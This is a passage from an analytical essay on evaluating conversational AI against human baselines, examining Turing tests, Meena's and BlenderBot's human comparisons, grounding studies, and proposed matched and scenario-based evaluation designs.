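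Knowing the person still helped some judges. One recognised the real man because he mentioned New Orleans, where they had been to a bachelor party. Others noticed that the AI overdid his style, with too many emojis or a favourite phrase at the wrong point in the conversation. A stranger would have had no reason to find this odd. Wellyanto and colleagues cite another study of the same kind of imitation, in which AI methods failed with people who knew the target and did far better with strangers.

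*Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues, 2026) describes a test with no separate judge. Four participants, some human and some AI, chat for three minutes with no set topic, and then each of them, including the AIs, names those they think are human. None of them knows how many of the four are human. In Jones and Bergen's test, by contrast, judges know they are talking to one person and one machine, so they can pick the more human of the two even if neither is convincing.

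The 17 human participants were right 72% of the time and the models 47%. Di Maio and colleagues used fairly small models, whose messages were on average more than three times as long as people's, so we can learn little from the result about the best systems. It is also unclear how often random guessing would be right. The researchers say they counted an answer as correct only if it named exactly the humans in the room, but some of their other figures are hard to reconcile with such a strict rule.

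The Turing Game, described in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025), puts two people and a machine in one conversation, and the people win only if both identify the machine. They can cooperate, but each must also convince the other that they are human. A person who seems like a machine can therefore lose the game for both, even when the machine is easy to spot.

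### Are ordinary users the judges who matter?

A defender of the usual Turing test could accept all of this and reply that most people who meet a chatbot posing as a human will be ordinary users. If they can't recognize the chatbot, a classifier that could is little comfort. In UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans*, Jones says people should be much less confident that strangers online are human. Bergen adds that plenty of people would like to use bots to obtain social security numbers or win votes.

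For fraud and covert persuasion, this reply seems right. Researchers want to measure the judges' mistakes, so using an expert judge would give the wrong answer. But accepting the reply also means accepting the main point of the relational view, that the result depends on who the users are. Llama with its persona usually lost to real people when students judged and usually won when online workers did. A researcher worried about fraud against pensioners would need pensioners as judges.

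Those judges would also have to be as unsuspecting as the victims are. In Jones and Bergen's test, everybody knew that one partner was a machine. The friends in the Personal Imitation Game didn't, and when asked afterwards, only 6 of 20 said they had suspected that a player might be an AI. Turing tests may therefore underestimate how easily a machine can fool people who aren't looking for one.

Even someone who cares only about ordinary users has a reason to ask whether the text contains differences between AI and human partners. If it does and people miss them, practice or detection software could help. If it doesn't, neither would work, and users would have to rely on something outside the conversation, such as proof of identity.

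The reply is much weaker when the question is how well a machine converses. A judge who takes slang as a sign of humanity hasn't found out whether the partner listened or made sense. Jones and Bergen expect results to shift quickly as people's ideas about AI change. ChatGPT 5.2 passed the test in 2026, but it could start to fail once enough Finns learn that models can write colloquial Finnish, even if it converses the same way.

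## Whether the human partners were tested on equal terms

Judges can misread a partner, but researchers can also test the human and AI partners under different conditions. If they recruit and brief the humans differently from the AI, or grade their replies differently, a gap in scores may have little to do with the partners themselves. Unequal conditions can also hide a real difference, so finding no gap doesn't show that the partners are equally good.

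The conversations behind Meena's human baseline are worth checking closely, since two of the best-known comparisons between chatbots and people depend on them.

### How Google collected Meena's human baseline

*Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* reports that people scored 86% on SSA, the average of how often replies are sensible and how often they are specific, and Meena scored 79%. None of the conversations had a set topic or purpose, and the human pairs followed mostly the same instructions as the people who talked with chatbots, but much else about the tests differed.

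| | Conversations with chatbots | Conversations between people |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Crowd workers | 21 company volunteers |
| What they knew | Their partner was a chatbot | Their partner was a person |
| Who labelled the replies | The worker who was chatting | Five outside crowd workers, by majority vote |

Each of the 100 human conversations needed two people, so the 21 volunteers took part in nine or ten each on average. A volunteer may have had less to say in a ninth chat with no set topic than in the first. The small number of volunteers also makes the 86% less precise than it looks, because a person who is vague in one conversation is probably vague in the next. If the volunteers' individual scores had a standard deviation of 8 points, for example, the 95% margin on their average would be about 3.4 points either way, or half the gap between them and Meena. Meena's score barely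 moved when its developers evaluated it again, but we can't infer from that how another 21 people would have scored.

It is also unclear who talked with Meena. Google Research's *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything* (2020), the announcement of the chatbot, describes the conversations as crowd-sourced. Roller and colleagues, who worked with the published logs, write that Google employees held the conversations, and point to greetings such as "Hi Meena!" Crowd workers could have typed the same greeting if the task named the chatbot, so it doesn't show which account is right. If employees talked with Meena, the difference in recruitment disappears, but some of them may have wanted their own company's chatbot to do well.

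The labelling could have raised or lowered the human scores. If each outside labeller has a 90% chance of finding a given human reply sensible, a majority of five would accept it 99% of the time. If each has only a 30% chance of calling a reply specific, the majority would do so just 16% of the time. Majority voting can therefore raise high scores and lower low ones even when the replies are the same, and it was used only for the human replies. Outside labellers can also miss a reference that a colleague would understand, which would lower the human score.

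Knowing what the partner is can change how people talk as well as how they grade. Meena's developers acknowledge that people occasionally say odd things to a chatbot to test its limits, and odd messages are harder to answer sensibly. In the published conversations, people averaged 8.2 tokens per message to Meena and 18.0 to each other. They may have been matching Meena's own replies, which averaged only 10.4 tokens, but the volunteers still had more than twice as much to respond to as Meena did.

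### Strangers with nothing to discuss

Neither the human partners nor the AI had a reason to talk, but this may have lowered the humans' scores more. The humans lost most of their points for not being specific, which is to be expected in a conversation without a purpose. Two people arranging a lift to the airport have to name a time and a place, so they will be specific without trying to be interesting.

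If giving the conversations a purpose had raised the people's specificity from 75% to 90%, their SSA would have been 93.5%, and Meena's 79% would have been 14.5 points behind instead of 7. A purpose might also have raised Meena's score, or lowered it by exposing mistakes that didn't matter in small talk. We can't tell from the scores which would have happened, because every conversation was open-ended.

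The volunteers may not have been complete strangers, though. Roller and colleagues found the volunteers' conversations "often rich and engaging", and suggest this is because the volunteers worked at the same company and perhaps knew each other. Pairs with no connection might have scored even lower.

### Two comparisons, one set of people

BlenderBot nearly tied with people, 49% to 51%, in a comparison that used these same human conversations, as Doğruöz and Skantze also point out. Both comparisons therefore depend on how 21 people chatted when they had nothing to talk about. If those people were unusually dull, both chatbots look better than they should, so BlenderBot's result doesn't independently confirm that chatbots had come close to people.

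BlenderBot's test removed one of the differences, because outside judges read both the BlenderBot conversations and the human ones. But BlenderBot had talked with crowd workers, while the people in the human conversations had talked with colleagues, and a partner affects how well a speaker can do.

Roller and colleagues' own figures suggest that recruitment matters. Judges found the employees more engaging than crowd workers and, by 59% to 41%, more human-sounding. Both groups were human, so this result is a reason not to read too much into small differences in human-likeness.

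Recruitment may not be the whole explanation. The crowd workers' conversations came from Blended Skill Talk, a chatbot training set. Its speakers had short invented biographies, and one speaker in each pair could send replies suggested by chatbots. If judges saw such conversations, some of the "human" lines came from a machine. Roller and colleagues still prefer to compare chatbots with crowd workers because other researchers can repeat that comparison more easily, but those researchers would need conversations that people wrote themselves.

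### Splitting the seven points

Suppose that the gap between people and Meena is the sum of four effects:

7 = *P* + *R* + *L* + *K*

Here *P* is the real difference between the partners, *R* the effect of recruitment, *L* the effect of labelling and *K* the effect of knowing what the partner is. A positive number adds to the human partners' lead. The three splits below are invented.

| Effect, in points of SSA | Split A | Split B | Split C |
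|---|---|---|---|
| Partner (*P*) | 7 | 1 | 12 |
| Recruitment (*R*) | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Labelling (*L*) | 0 | 1 | −4 |
| Knowledge (*K*) | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| Total | 7 | 7 | 7 |

In split A, the published gap is accurate. In split B, colleagues chat better than crowd workers, majority voting raises the colleagues' scores slightly, and workers make Meena's task harder by testing its limits, so Meena is almost level with people. In split C, outside labellers miss much of what the colleagues mean, and workers are lenient with Meena because they know it is a machine, so Meena is much further behind people than the published scores suggest.

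All three fit the data perfectly, because the study has only two groups, and all four factors that could explain the gap differ between them. With two options for each factor, there are 16 possible combinations, and the study covers two. Collecting more conversations of the same two kinds would make the estimate of 7 more precise but wouldn't show how to divide it among the factors. Even adding the effects together is an assumption, because knowing that a partner is a machine might influence someone chatting with it more than it would influence an outside labeller.

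### The same words under a different label

Researchers can isolate part of *K* by giving people the same text and changing only its stated author. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) reports doing this with students in Germany. Participants answered a series of questions, reading a partner's answer after each of their own. They believed the exchange was live, but six people, or a language model playing six invented students, had written the partner's answers in advance.

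In the part of the study that varied the label, 334 participants discussed personal topics. They then chose one of nine pictures of overlapping circles to show how close they felt to their partner. Those who believed the partner was human averaged 4.17, and those who believed it was an AI averaged 3.72. Participants who actually received the AI's answers averaged 4.11, and those who received human answers averaged 3.77, a smaller difference that wasn't statistically significant.

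Participants also wrote shorter replies when they thought they were writing to an AI. This couldn't affect the partner's answers in this experiment because they already existed. In a live chat, shorter replies would give the chatbot less to respond to, so it could score lower because participants thought it was an AI, even if the labellers didn't know what participants thought.

The penalty isn't always so clear. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026) asked people to rate advice for a friend facing a break-up. Either a person or GPT-4 had written the advice, and it was labelled as human or AI. In the first experiment, with 641 participants, the label had no significant effect at the strict 1% threshold they used. They had already excluded almost a third of the original participants for failing to recall what they had been told about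 the author, so they repeated the label on every page of a second experiment with 500 participants. There, advice labelled as human averaged 3.91 out of 5 for quality, against 3.60 for advice labelled as AI. Who actually wrote the advice made a bigger difference, with GPT-4's advice averaging 4.05 and the human advice 3.46.

In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), labelling the partner as an AI made almost no difference to the effect of a live conversation about a policy. Support for the policy rose by 13.1 points out of 100 with the label and 12.6 without it. The researchers had set limits in advance for what would count as negligible, and could rule out a change of more than 5.2 points in how warmly people felt towards the chatbot. But they didn't test the effect of claiming that the partner was human, and participants without the label may have assumed they were talking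 to a chatbot anyway.

A partner's appearance can matter too. *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (2025) pooled earlier studies of people's responses to human and artificial partners. People rated artificial partners less likeable and less competent than human partners when the two looked different, but the differences were not significant when their appearances matched.

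In the two experiments that found a penalty, it was about a quarter of a standard deviation. For a rough estimate of what this could mean for Meena, suppose labellers' impressions follow a normal curve and they say "yes" whenever an impression is good enough. If they say yes 79% of the time, improving every impression by a quarter of a standard deviation would raise this to about 85%, closing most of the gap with the people's 86%. The true effect on SSA is probably smaller, because closeness and the quality of advice are more personal judgments than whether a reply makes sense. But it needn't be zero, and the calculation leaves out any change in how people talk.

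### What recent standards require

Research on vision shows that the same people can score above or below an AI model depending on how they are tested. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave people and 20 AI models the same questions about images. When people saw each image for only 80 milliseconds before reading the question, their accuracy was 67%, and 13 models scored higher. When they read the question first and looked for as long as they liked, their accuracy was 81%, and only 6 models scored higher. The effect may be smaller in conversation, which has no equivalent of an 80-millisecond glimpse.

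Readers often cannot tell whether people and models were tested on equal terms. Kang and colleagues examined 101 reports introducing visual tests and found that 52 gave no human baseline. Another 28 gave a human score without the number of participants, and only one report mentioned a time limit. Kang and colleagues recommend giving people and models the same items, answer options and scoring, and reporting how many people answered each item and how much they agreed.

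*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) similarly recommends that developers who test models for dangerous chemical and biological capabilities describe who the human participants were, how the developers recruited them and elicited their performance, and how the human test differed from the AI's. Meena's developers reported much of this years earlier, so their baseline is weak more because of its design than because of its reporting.

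NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of nine countries and the European Union, advises evaluators to use the same scoring criteria and graders for all the outputs they compare. The design breaks this rule, which is meant for comparisons between models but seems at least as important when one side is human.

NAAIMES is more flexible about how models produce their outputs, because a model's response to a poorly suited prompt reveals little about what it can do. People tested in poorly suited conditions also reveal little about their abilities. Meena's developers had tuned how they selected its replies, while the volunteers got no comparable help. Testing how well people can converse would require volunteers who had at least a chance to practise and a reason to try, though untrained volunteers may be the fairer choice for testing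 how people usually chat.

*CogGym* (2026) matches test conditions in psychology experiments by giving models the same instructions, materials and answer options that people received. It can also run each experiment again with new participants to check that the converted version still works. Conversation is harder to match because each reply changes what the partner says next.

### Can a rough baseline still rank chatbots?

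A defender of Meena's evaluation can reply that its main purpose was to compare chatbots, which requires only a rough human baseline. If the baseline is off by five points, every chatbot's distance from it changes by the same amount and their order stays the same. Meena also scored 23 points above its nearest outside rival, a gap far too large to be noise.

BlenderBot's results support this defence. Roller and colleagues compared nine versions of their chatbot with both Meena and the human conversations. The same version came first in both comparisons, and the same three came last, in the same order. The rank correlation across all nine was about 0.85, and most of the disagreement was among versions that scored within three points of each other against the human conversations.

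But researchers include the human baseline to find out how far a chatbot is from a person, and an error in the baseline would distort that figure even if it cancels out when we compare chatbots. The defence also holds only if all the chatbots had equally demanding partners. If Google's employees talked with Meena and crowd workers with its rivals, even the ranking could be biased, though probably not by 23 points.

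### What a matched baseline needs

To attribute a difference in results to the type of partner, researchers should recruit participants from one pool and randomly assign each to a person or a machine. Both kinds of partner should use the same interface and opening message, reply with similar delays, and receive the same instructions, including any purpose for the conversation. The human partners should also suit the claim being tested, since outperforming bored crowd workers doesn't show that a chatbot can outperform a good conversationalist.

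The same number of labellers should then grade both sides in the same way, without knowing which is which. In a small pilot study, Doğruöz and Skantze corrected spelling and capital letters before judges read the conversations, so that formatting wouldn't identify the chatbot. This also removes part of how each partner writes, so it suits a test of coherence better than one of human-likeness. Researchers also need enough different people as well as enough conversations, and a margin of error that allows for each person's habits.

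Deciding what to tell participants about their partner is harder. In 2019, See and colleagues did not say whether the partner was a human or a chatbot. This treated both equally, but people who suspect a machine may start testing human partners too. Researchers can instead vary the real partner and the stated one separately, as Kleinert and colleagues did, though this means deceiving some participants. To compare how well the partners converse, researchers need participants to believe the same thing about both. To learn whether people who know they are talking to a chatbot will be happier with it than with a person, researchers should label both truthfully and count any lower ratings the chatbot gets for being a machine as part of the result.

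## Whether equality in open chat carries over to other conversations

Even a fair comparison in open conversation would only show who is better at open conversation. BlenderBot nearly tied with people in an open conversation test, 49% to 51%, but its users might also want to make plans with it or tell it bad news. Doğruöz and Skantze tested it on a wider range of conversations in 2021 and it did badly, though it is less clear that the wider range was the reason.

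### One tester and sixteen kinds of conversation

Doğruöz and Skantze used the 2.7-billion-parameter BlenderBot, the version that had come closest to people. One tester had 16 typed conversations with it and 16 with a human stranger. With each partner, every conversation was a different speech event, such as complaining or asking a favour, and the tester had to keep pursuing it even if the replies made no sense. The human partner knew nothing about speech events or the study's purpose. The researchers asked this partner to be cooperative and to "erase" each conversation from memory before the next, because BlenderBot wouldn't remember anything either.

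Judges then read the two conversations for each speech event side by side, believing that both partners were chatbots. They said which conversation was more coherent, which partner sounded more human and which they would prefer for a long conversation. Five judges rated each pair on a scale from −3 (definitely BlenderBot) to 3 (definitely the human). The table gives the median for five of the events, with the mean in brackets.

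| Speech event | More coherent | More human | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-making | 3 (1.6) | 2 (1.4) | 2 (1.4) |
| Breaking bad news | 3 (2.6) | 3 (2.8) | 3 (3.0) |
| Gossip | 1 (1.4) | 2 (1.4) | 2 (1.2) |
| Persuading | 1 (1.0) | 1 (0.0) | 0 (0.0) |
| Small talk | 3 (2.2) | 3 (2.2) | 3 (1.8) |

On average, judges preferred the human in 15 of the 16 events and were evenly split on the other, persuading. Length doesn't explain this, because BlenderBot's messages were longer than the human's (16.4 words to 11.6) and the conversations had about the same number of turns.

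### How BlenderBot lost track of 1,000 dollars

In the decision-making conversation, the tester told BlenderBot that they had 1,000 dollars and should decide together how to spend it. BlenderBot called this a good idea, asked about the tester's hobbies and mentioned that it liked video games. Doğruöz and Skantze point out that the remark about video games could pass for an indirect suggestion. But when the tester asked for its plan, BlenderBot said it would probably buy a new game and asked what the tester did for fun.

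The tester then asked how they should split the money, and BlenderBot suggested going to the bank for a cashier's cheque. The tester said they didn't need one and asked how much BlenderBot needed. It replied that it wasn't sure what cashing a cheque would cost. When the tester pointed out that they already had cash, BlenderBot said that was very nice, asked about pets and said it had a cat called Mittens.

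Most of these replies are somewhat related to the previous message but ignore the decision the two partners are supposed to be making. BlenderBot treated a question about splitting the money as a general question about banking. The human partner, given the same problem, suggested a holiday or an investment and asked what the tester thought. When the tester proposed considering both short-term and long-term options, the human asked what "short-term" meant.

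Doğruöz and Skantze suggest that BlenderBot may have learned mostly from small talk, or that its memory was too short. By a rough count, the message about the 1,000 dollars was just passing out of its 128-token range when the cat appeared, so memory may explain the cat, but it can't explain the video game or the cheque, because the whole conversation still fitted when they came up.

### Was the purpose really the problem?

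BlenderBot lost even in small talk, where it should have held its own if it failed elsewhere because the conversations had a purpose. The human's average lead on the preference question was 1.8 in small talk and 1.9 across the other 15 events, and it was smaller in decision-making and gossip than in small talk. The kind of conversation therefore can't by itself explain why BlenderBot nearly tied with people in one study and lost heavily in the other.

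The small-talk result is also weak evidence. With five judges, a median of 3 and a mean of 1.8 are only possible if three judges gave the human the maximum score and the other two scores summed to zero. All five judges read the same pair of conversations, and a chatbot that loses half of its small-talk comparisons will often lose any given one, so this result doesn't refute the earlier 49% either.

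Other differences between the studies could have hurt BlenderBot. The tester knew which partner was the machine, and the published transcripts suggest that this affected how the tester behaved. When giving instructions to the human, the tester first chatted about dinner, asked what the human would like to eat and then explained how to make lentil soup step by step. With BlenderBot, the tester announced at once that it was looking for a recipe, named one ingredient and never reached the second step. BlenderBot followed the instructions badly and kept asking for the tester's favourite recipe, but the tester was also less patient with it. Doğruöz and Skantze acknowledge this limitation and explain that BlenderBot took about 30 seconds to reply, which made it hard to disguise.

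Also, only one person served as the human partner. This person had been told to cooperate and, after a few conversations, could presumably guess that the stranger would want something. The people who had nearly tied with BlenderBot were volunteers with no particular task.

The transcripts are therefore more convincing than the ratings. They show BlenderBot agreeing to do someone's grocery shopping and then offering to take that person to the shop, which is a failure regardless of what a human would have done. But they don't show that BlenderBot fell further behind people when the conversation had a purpose.

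For future studies, Doğruöz and Skantze suggest giving a chatbot the first part of a conversation between two people and comparing its next reply with the human one. This would prevent the tester from treating the chatbot and the human differently. But judges would see only one chatbot reply at a time, so they could miss a change that takes several replies, such as BlenderBot's move from the money to the cat.

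### Language models and small talk

Three years later, language models had trouble with small talk, the one speech event that chatbots were supposed to have mastered. In *More than Chit-Chat* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2024), three volunteers held 150 small-talk conversations, 50 each, with ChatGPT-3.5, Gemini Pro and LLaMA-2. Each model's instructions described it as a friendly companion who makes casual small talk. Two assistants rated every message from 1 to 5 without knowing who had written it.

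| Quality, from low to high | Models | Volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| Wordiness | 4.55 | 1.23 |
| Specificity | 4.54 | 1.66 |
| Coherence of theme | 1.88 | 4.56 |
| Positive tone | 3.02 | 2.99 |

The models also became wordier and less coherent as a conversation went on. Volunteers complained that the models asked too many questions at once or gave replies that left them with nothing to say. One volunteer felt reprimanded for giving an opinion about phones.

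The human scores come from the volunteers' own messages in these chats, so the study has no human partner to compare with the models. A volunteer trying to answer five questions at once may write differently from one talking to a friend. Three people are also very few, and the assistants could probably guess from a message's length whether a model wrote it.

The choice of criteria also matters. Meena's developers rewarded specificity, whereas Ramnauth and colleagues, drawing on research into human small talk, count it as a fault. Being more specific could therefore raise a chatbot's SSA while making it worse at small talk, which made up nearly all of the Meena evaluation.

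Much of the problem seems to have been the models' default style. Ramnauth and colleagues added a second copy of GPT-3.5 that checked each reply for length, tone, specificity and coherence and sent corrections to the first. In 50 further conversations, the replies became shorter, more coherent and less specific. The researchers then put both versions into a small robot and had 25 people talk to each. Twenty-one were dissatisfied with the original version's replies. Twenty-three described the corrected version's replies with words such as "relevant" and "natural", and one participant said it was better at small talk than most of their friends.

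### Different errors

Language models also make different mistakes from the chatbots of BlenderBot's time. Mendonça, Trancoso and Lavie (2024), in *SODA-EVAL*, read 100 dialogues written by GPT-3.5 and noted what was wrong with each reply. They compared the results with the labels that ABC-Eval's annotators had given to messages from four older chatbots.

| Fault | GPT-3.5 | Older chatbots |
|---|---|---|
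| Irrelevant reply | 0% | 48% |
| Lapse of common sense | 12% | 28% |
| Incoherence, including contradictions | 14% | 15% |
| Repetition | 8% | 7% |
| No fault found | 71% | 47% |

Irrelevant replies, the fault that ruined BlenderBot's conversation about the money, had almost disappeared, but contradictions had not. In one dialogue, a woman worries that she won't find another job that pays as well as her current one, then says that her current job doesn't pay well. Mendonça and colleagues later had GPT-4 label more than 120,000 replies and got similar results. Human checkers accepted 86% of the faults GPT-4 reported in a sample.

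The improvement in relevance is probably real, but the comparison exaggerates it. GPT-3.5 wrote both sides of each dialogue from a short story it was given, so no user changed the subject, misread a message or insisted on an answer. Staying relevant is much easier when the same model writes the question and the reply. The 48% figure for older chatbots also seems to combine several kinds of fault, since the original study found that they ignored the user in only about 10% of their messages.

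If contradictions are now the main fault, small talk is a poor way to test for them, because people making small talk tend not to challenge them.

### Building common ground

A partner can stay relevant and consistent without establishing that both sides mean the same thing. According to a principle from Herbert Clark's work, people check their understanding only as far as their purpose requires. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, illustrate this with air traffic control, which may need perfect accuracy, and a chat in a checkout line, which needs only politeness. Open conversation is usually closer to the checkout line, so a chatbot could do well in it even if it is bad at building common ground.

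Zeng and colleagues used a task that requires this ability. One partner, the director, saw 12 pictures of baskets in a certain order and described them by text. The other, the matcher, had to pick them out from 16 pictures and put them in the same order. The baskets had no obvious names, so the partners had to invent descriptions. Each pair did four rounds with the same baskets in different orders. A person or GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, could play either role, and human participants didn't know whether their partner was a person or the model.

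The 32 pairs of people improved from 80% correct to over 90%, and used fewer words each round. One pair ended up calling a basket the "scary rodent", which made sense only because they had worked it out together. When GPT-5.2 directed a human matcher, accuracy began at 85% but fell by about 15 points a round. When a human directed GPT-5.2, accuracy began lowest and didn't improve, even though these pairs wrote the most.

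These people were strangers typing to each other online, much like participants in an open evaluation. Once they had a task, they built personal common ground within about an hour, but GPT-5.2 did not do the same with them.

But part of the failure may have a simpler cause than misunderstanding between partners. In later rounds, GPT-5.2 sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order. The researchers had turned off the model's step-by-step reasoning to keep its replies quick. When they turned it on for a few games between two copies of GPT-5.2, accuracy stayed between 83% and 100%, with no steady decline. Accuracy had little room to rise, but Zeng and colleagues see no sign of common ground in these games because it didn't rise steadily. They didn't test the reasoning version with human partners, so we don't know whether reasoning would have helped there.

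A similar experiment in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026) used tangrams, abstract shapes that are also hard to name. Pairs of people and pairs of models both improved with practice, but mixed pairs did badly, even when the model was prompted to write more like a person. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026) compares pairs of models with artificial pairs that keep the same task but have no shared history, and concludes that the models succeed without forming agreements specific to their partner. Two copies of a model may succeed simply because both would describe a shape the same way, an advantage a human partner wouldn't have.

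Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*, found little learning in a puzzle task either. Forty people each solved four puzzles with GPT-4.1 that reused the same pieces, and the pairs were no more accurate by the end. People soon shortened their descriptions to phrases such as "the checkerboard", while GPT-4.1 kept calling that piece the pink piece with a checkerboard pattern. Some people also adopted the model's identification numbers for the pieces, so people did most of the adapting. The study included no pairs of people, however, so it can't show how much better two people would have done on the same puzzles.

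Records of ordinary use point in the same direction but are harder to interpret. In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) found that users clarified something in 6% of their messages and models in only 2%. People who played the assistant in another set of conversations also clarified in only 2% of their messages, so the difference may come from the assistant's role rather than a weakness of the models.

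Corrections are better evidence. Users corrected a misunderstanding in 18% of their messages to models and 3% of those to human assistants, although the tasks differed. Shaikh and colleagues also collected real requests that called for a question before an answer, such as one about the causes of tailbone pain. Models asked a suitable question only about 2% of the time. As with small talk, this is partly default behaviour. On the full set of requests, some of which needed no question, a small model scored 54% with a separate program signalling when to ask, while models without this help averaged 23%.

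Models may be better at noticing misunderstandings than at dealing with them. In *Understanding Common Ground Misalignment in Goal-Oriented Dialog* by Sarkar, Srikanth and colleagues (2025), annotators marked misunderstandings in 200 conversations between people fixing computer problems. GPT-4o's best score for finding the same passages was 51 out of 100, and it tended to miss subtle misunderstandings. But the annotators' agreement with one another was only 44 to 66 on a similar measure, so GPT-4o wasn't clearly worse than a person. GPT-4o also only read the conversations and didn't have to ask questions to clear up the misunderstandings.

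### Has the weakness moved?

Conversational AI's weakness may have shifted from purposeful talk to casual talk. BlenderBot could chat but couldn't decide how to spend money. People were soon using ChatGPT for many kinds of tasks, even though it made awkward small talk.

The evidence only half supports this. Awkward small talk seems fairly easy to fix, since a second model's corrections made GPT-3.5 much better at it. In Jones and Bergen's Turing test, judges made small talk in most games and still picked GPT-4.5 over a real person 73% of the time when it had a suitable persona. The basket task shows that models can still do poorly in purposeful talk.

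A better dividing line may be how much the partners have to work out together. Models do well when a user can state the purpose in one message and the model can meet it in its reply, as with much of the advice and writing that people ask ChatGPT for. They do worse when the meaning of a message depends on what the partners settled several turns ago. Planning a trip together depends on such earlier agreements, while small talk and recipe requests rarely do.

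This is still a guess, because the studies used different models, tasks and measures, and none compared the same model with people in both casual and purposeful conversation. The basket results also date from early 2026, and newer models may do better.

### An experiment that would settle it

Kleinert and colleagues have come closest to testing this, by varying the topic of conversation. They gave 322 students either eight light questions or eight personal ones, and showed them answers written by people or by a language model. All the students believed that their partner was human. After the personal questions, they felt closer to the model than to people, 4.48 to 3.85 on the nine-point scale. After the light questions, they felt closer to people, 4.33 to 3.82. The second gap wasn't significant on its own, but the difference between the two gaps was, so a test of small talk alone would have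 given the wrong idea about personal conversation.

However, the study can't show whether equality in open chat carries over to other conversations. The partner's answers already existed, so neither the people nor the model could lose the thread of a conversation. The students also had set questions in both conditions, so neither condition was open conversation. Finally, the study measured closeness, which isn't the same as conversing well.

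A decisive experiment would combine both kinds of partner, human and AI, with both kinds of instruction, a specific purpose and none. Judges would compare a human partner with an AI partner under the same instruction. If *P* is the share of comparisons in which they prefer the human, the number to look at is

*D* = *P*(purpose) − *P*(open)

If *D* is close to zero, the result in open conversation carries over. If judges prefer people 51% of the time in open conversation and 75% of the time when there is a purpose, *D* is 24 points, and the open test overstates how well the chatbot compares with people. A negative *D* would mean that the open test understates this, which could well happen with a model that is clumsy at small talk and good at giving advice. Some errors largely cancel out in *D*. For example, dull human partners should lower both shares.

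The experiment would need the same safeguards as any matched baseline, including random assignment, many people in each role, and testers and judges who don't know which partner is a machine. It would also need to include conversations with several purposes, some of which take many turns to achieve, because a model might be good at giving instructions but bad at making plans.

To estimate *D* to within 10 points either way, researchers would need about 190 independent comparisons of conversations with a purpose and 190 of conversations without one. Each comparison uses one conversation with a person and one with a machine, so they would need about 760 conversations, compared with 32 in Doğruöz and Skantze's pilot.

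## Tests that give both partners a scenario

Developers who doubt the results of open-ended conversation tests can test a chatbot in the kind of conversation it is meant for. In a scenario-based evaluation, researchers tell participants the situation and why they are talking. Doğruöz and Skantze proposed such evaluations after their 16-event pilot, in which BlenderBot did badly. In a later article, they added that both the user and the chatbot should probably get a more detailed description of the setting.

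Scenarios give the conversation a purpose that judges can check it against. But they also require researchers to make many more decisions, and a poor choice of scenario or partner could mislead researchers as badly as small talk does.

### From the intended use to a scoring sheet

Together, the two articles suggest a procedure, though neither sets it out in full. Researchers begin with the chatbot's intended use and list the speech events it involves. A travel assistant has to make plans and sometimes break bad news, such as a cancelled flight, but few people will gossip with it. The researchers then recruit human partners who have the same information as the chatbot, and brief both partners on the setting and purpose. Judges assess each conversation against its purpose. Researchers report the results for each event separately, because an average would hide the difference between a chatbot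 good at planning and one good at breaking bad news.

Suppose the event is planning a trip on a fixed budget. A participant plays a traveller, and either a person or a chatbot plays the helper. Both read that the traveller and a friend have €600 for a weekend in Lisbon and need a plan by the end of the conversation.

Each partner also gets a private card. The traveller's card says that they can't leave before 6 p.m. on Friday, that the friend has a bad knee and can't manage steep hills, and that they would like one good dinner. The helper's card lists prices.

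| Option | Price |
|---|---|
| Return flight leaving Friday, 4 p.m. | €80 each |
| Return flight leaving Friday, 8 p.m. | €110 each |
| Hotel on a steep hill | €90 a night |
| Hotel by the river | €120 a night |
| Good dinner for two | €70 |

The cheapest flights and hotel cost €340 for two nights but break two of the traveller's conditions, which the helper can learn only through conversation. Flights and a hotel that meet the conditions cost €460, leaving €140 for the dinner and everything else. The traveller mentions the knee only when asked about the friend or after the helper has suggested a hotel. A helper who learns about the knee late has to change the hotel while remembering the flight time and the budget.

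| Question | Who answers it | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does the plan cost €600 or less? | Researcher | Yes or no |
| Do the flight and hotel meet the traveller's conditions? | Researcher | Yes or no for each |
| Do both partners describe the same plan afterwards? | Researcher | Yes or no |
| How often did the helper forget or contradict something already settled? | Two readers who don't know which helper is the chatbot | Number of times |
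| Would you plan another trip with this partner? | Traveller | 1 to 5 |

The researchers shouldn't add these answers together, since a friendly manner doesn't make up for a plan that costs €700. They also need enough conversations to tell the partners apart. If human helpers produce a plan that meets every condition 80% of the time and the chatbot 70%, with 100 conversations each, the 95% margin on the ten-point gap is about 12 points either way, which is too wide to rule out no difference.

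Other events need different sheets. For a conversation that breaks bad news, researchers might ask whether the listener understood what had happened and felt treated with consideration. Those answers are still ratings, so using a scenario doesn't remove the problems of human judgment from every kind of conversation.

### Replacing one reply at a time

Researchers can use next-reply substitution to keep testers from treating the two partners differently. In this design, which Doğruöz and Skantze suggested after their pilot, a machine's reply is compared with the real one at a chosen turn of a human conversation.

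In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues*, Lu, Jeuring and Gatt (2025) used a negotiation training exercise as the scenario. At each of 23 turns, raters chose between a scripted reply and one from a small language model that the researchers had trained on similar exercises. Each of the 38 raters judged about half the turns. In 20 of the turns, fewer than half of the raters preferred the model's reply. Support for the model ranged from 5% to 68% across the 23 turns.

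Ratings of the model's replies also fell as the conversation went on, while ratings of the scripted replies rose. On a five-point scale of overall quality, the gap moved in the script's favour by 0.029 points a turn, or about 0.6 points over the whole exercise. A test that sampled only the opening turns would have missed this. But the human replies came from a best-practice script that its writers could revise, so the result doesn't show how the model compares with a person answering live.

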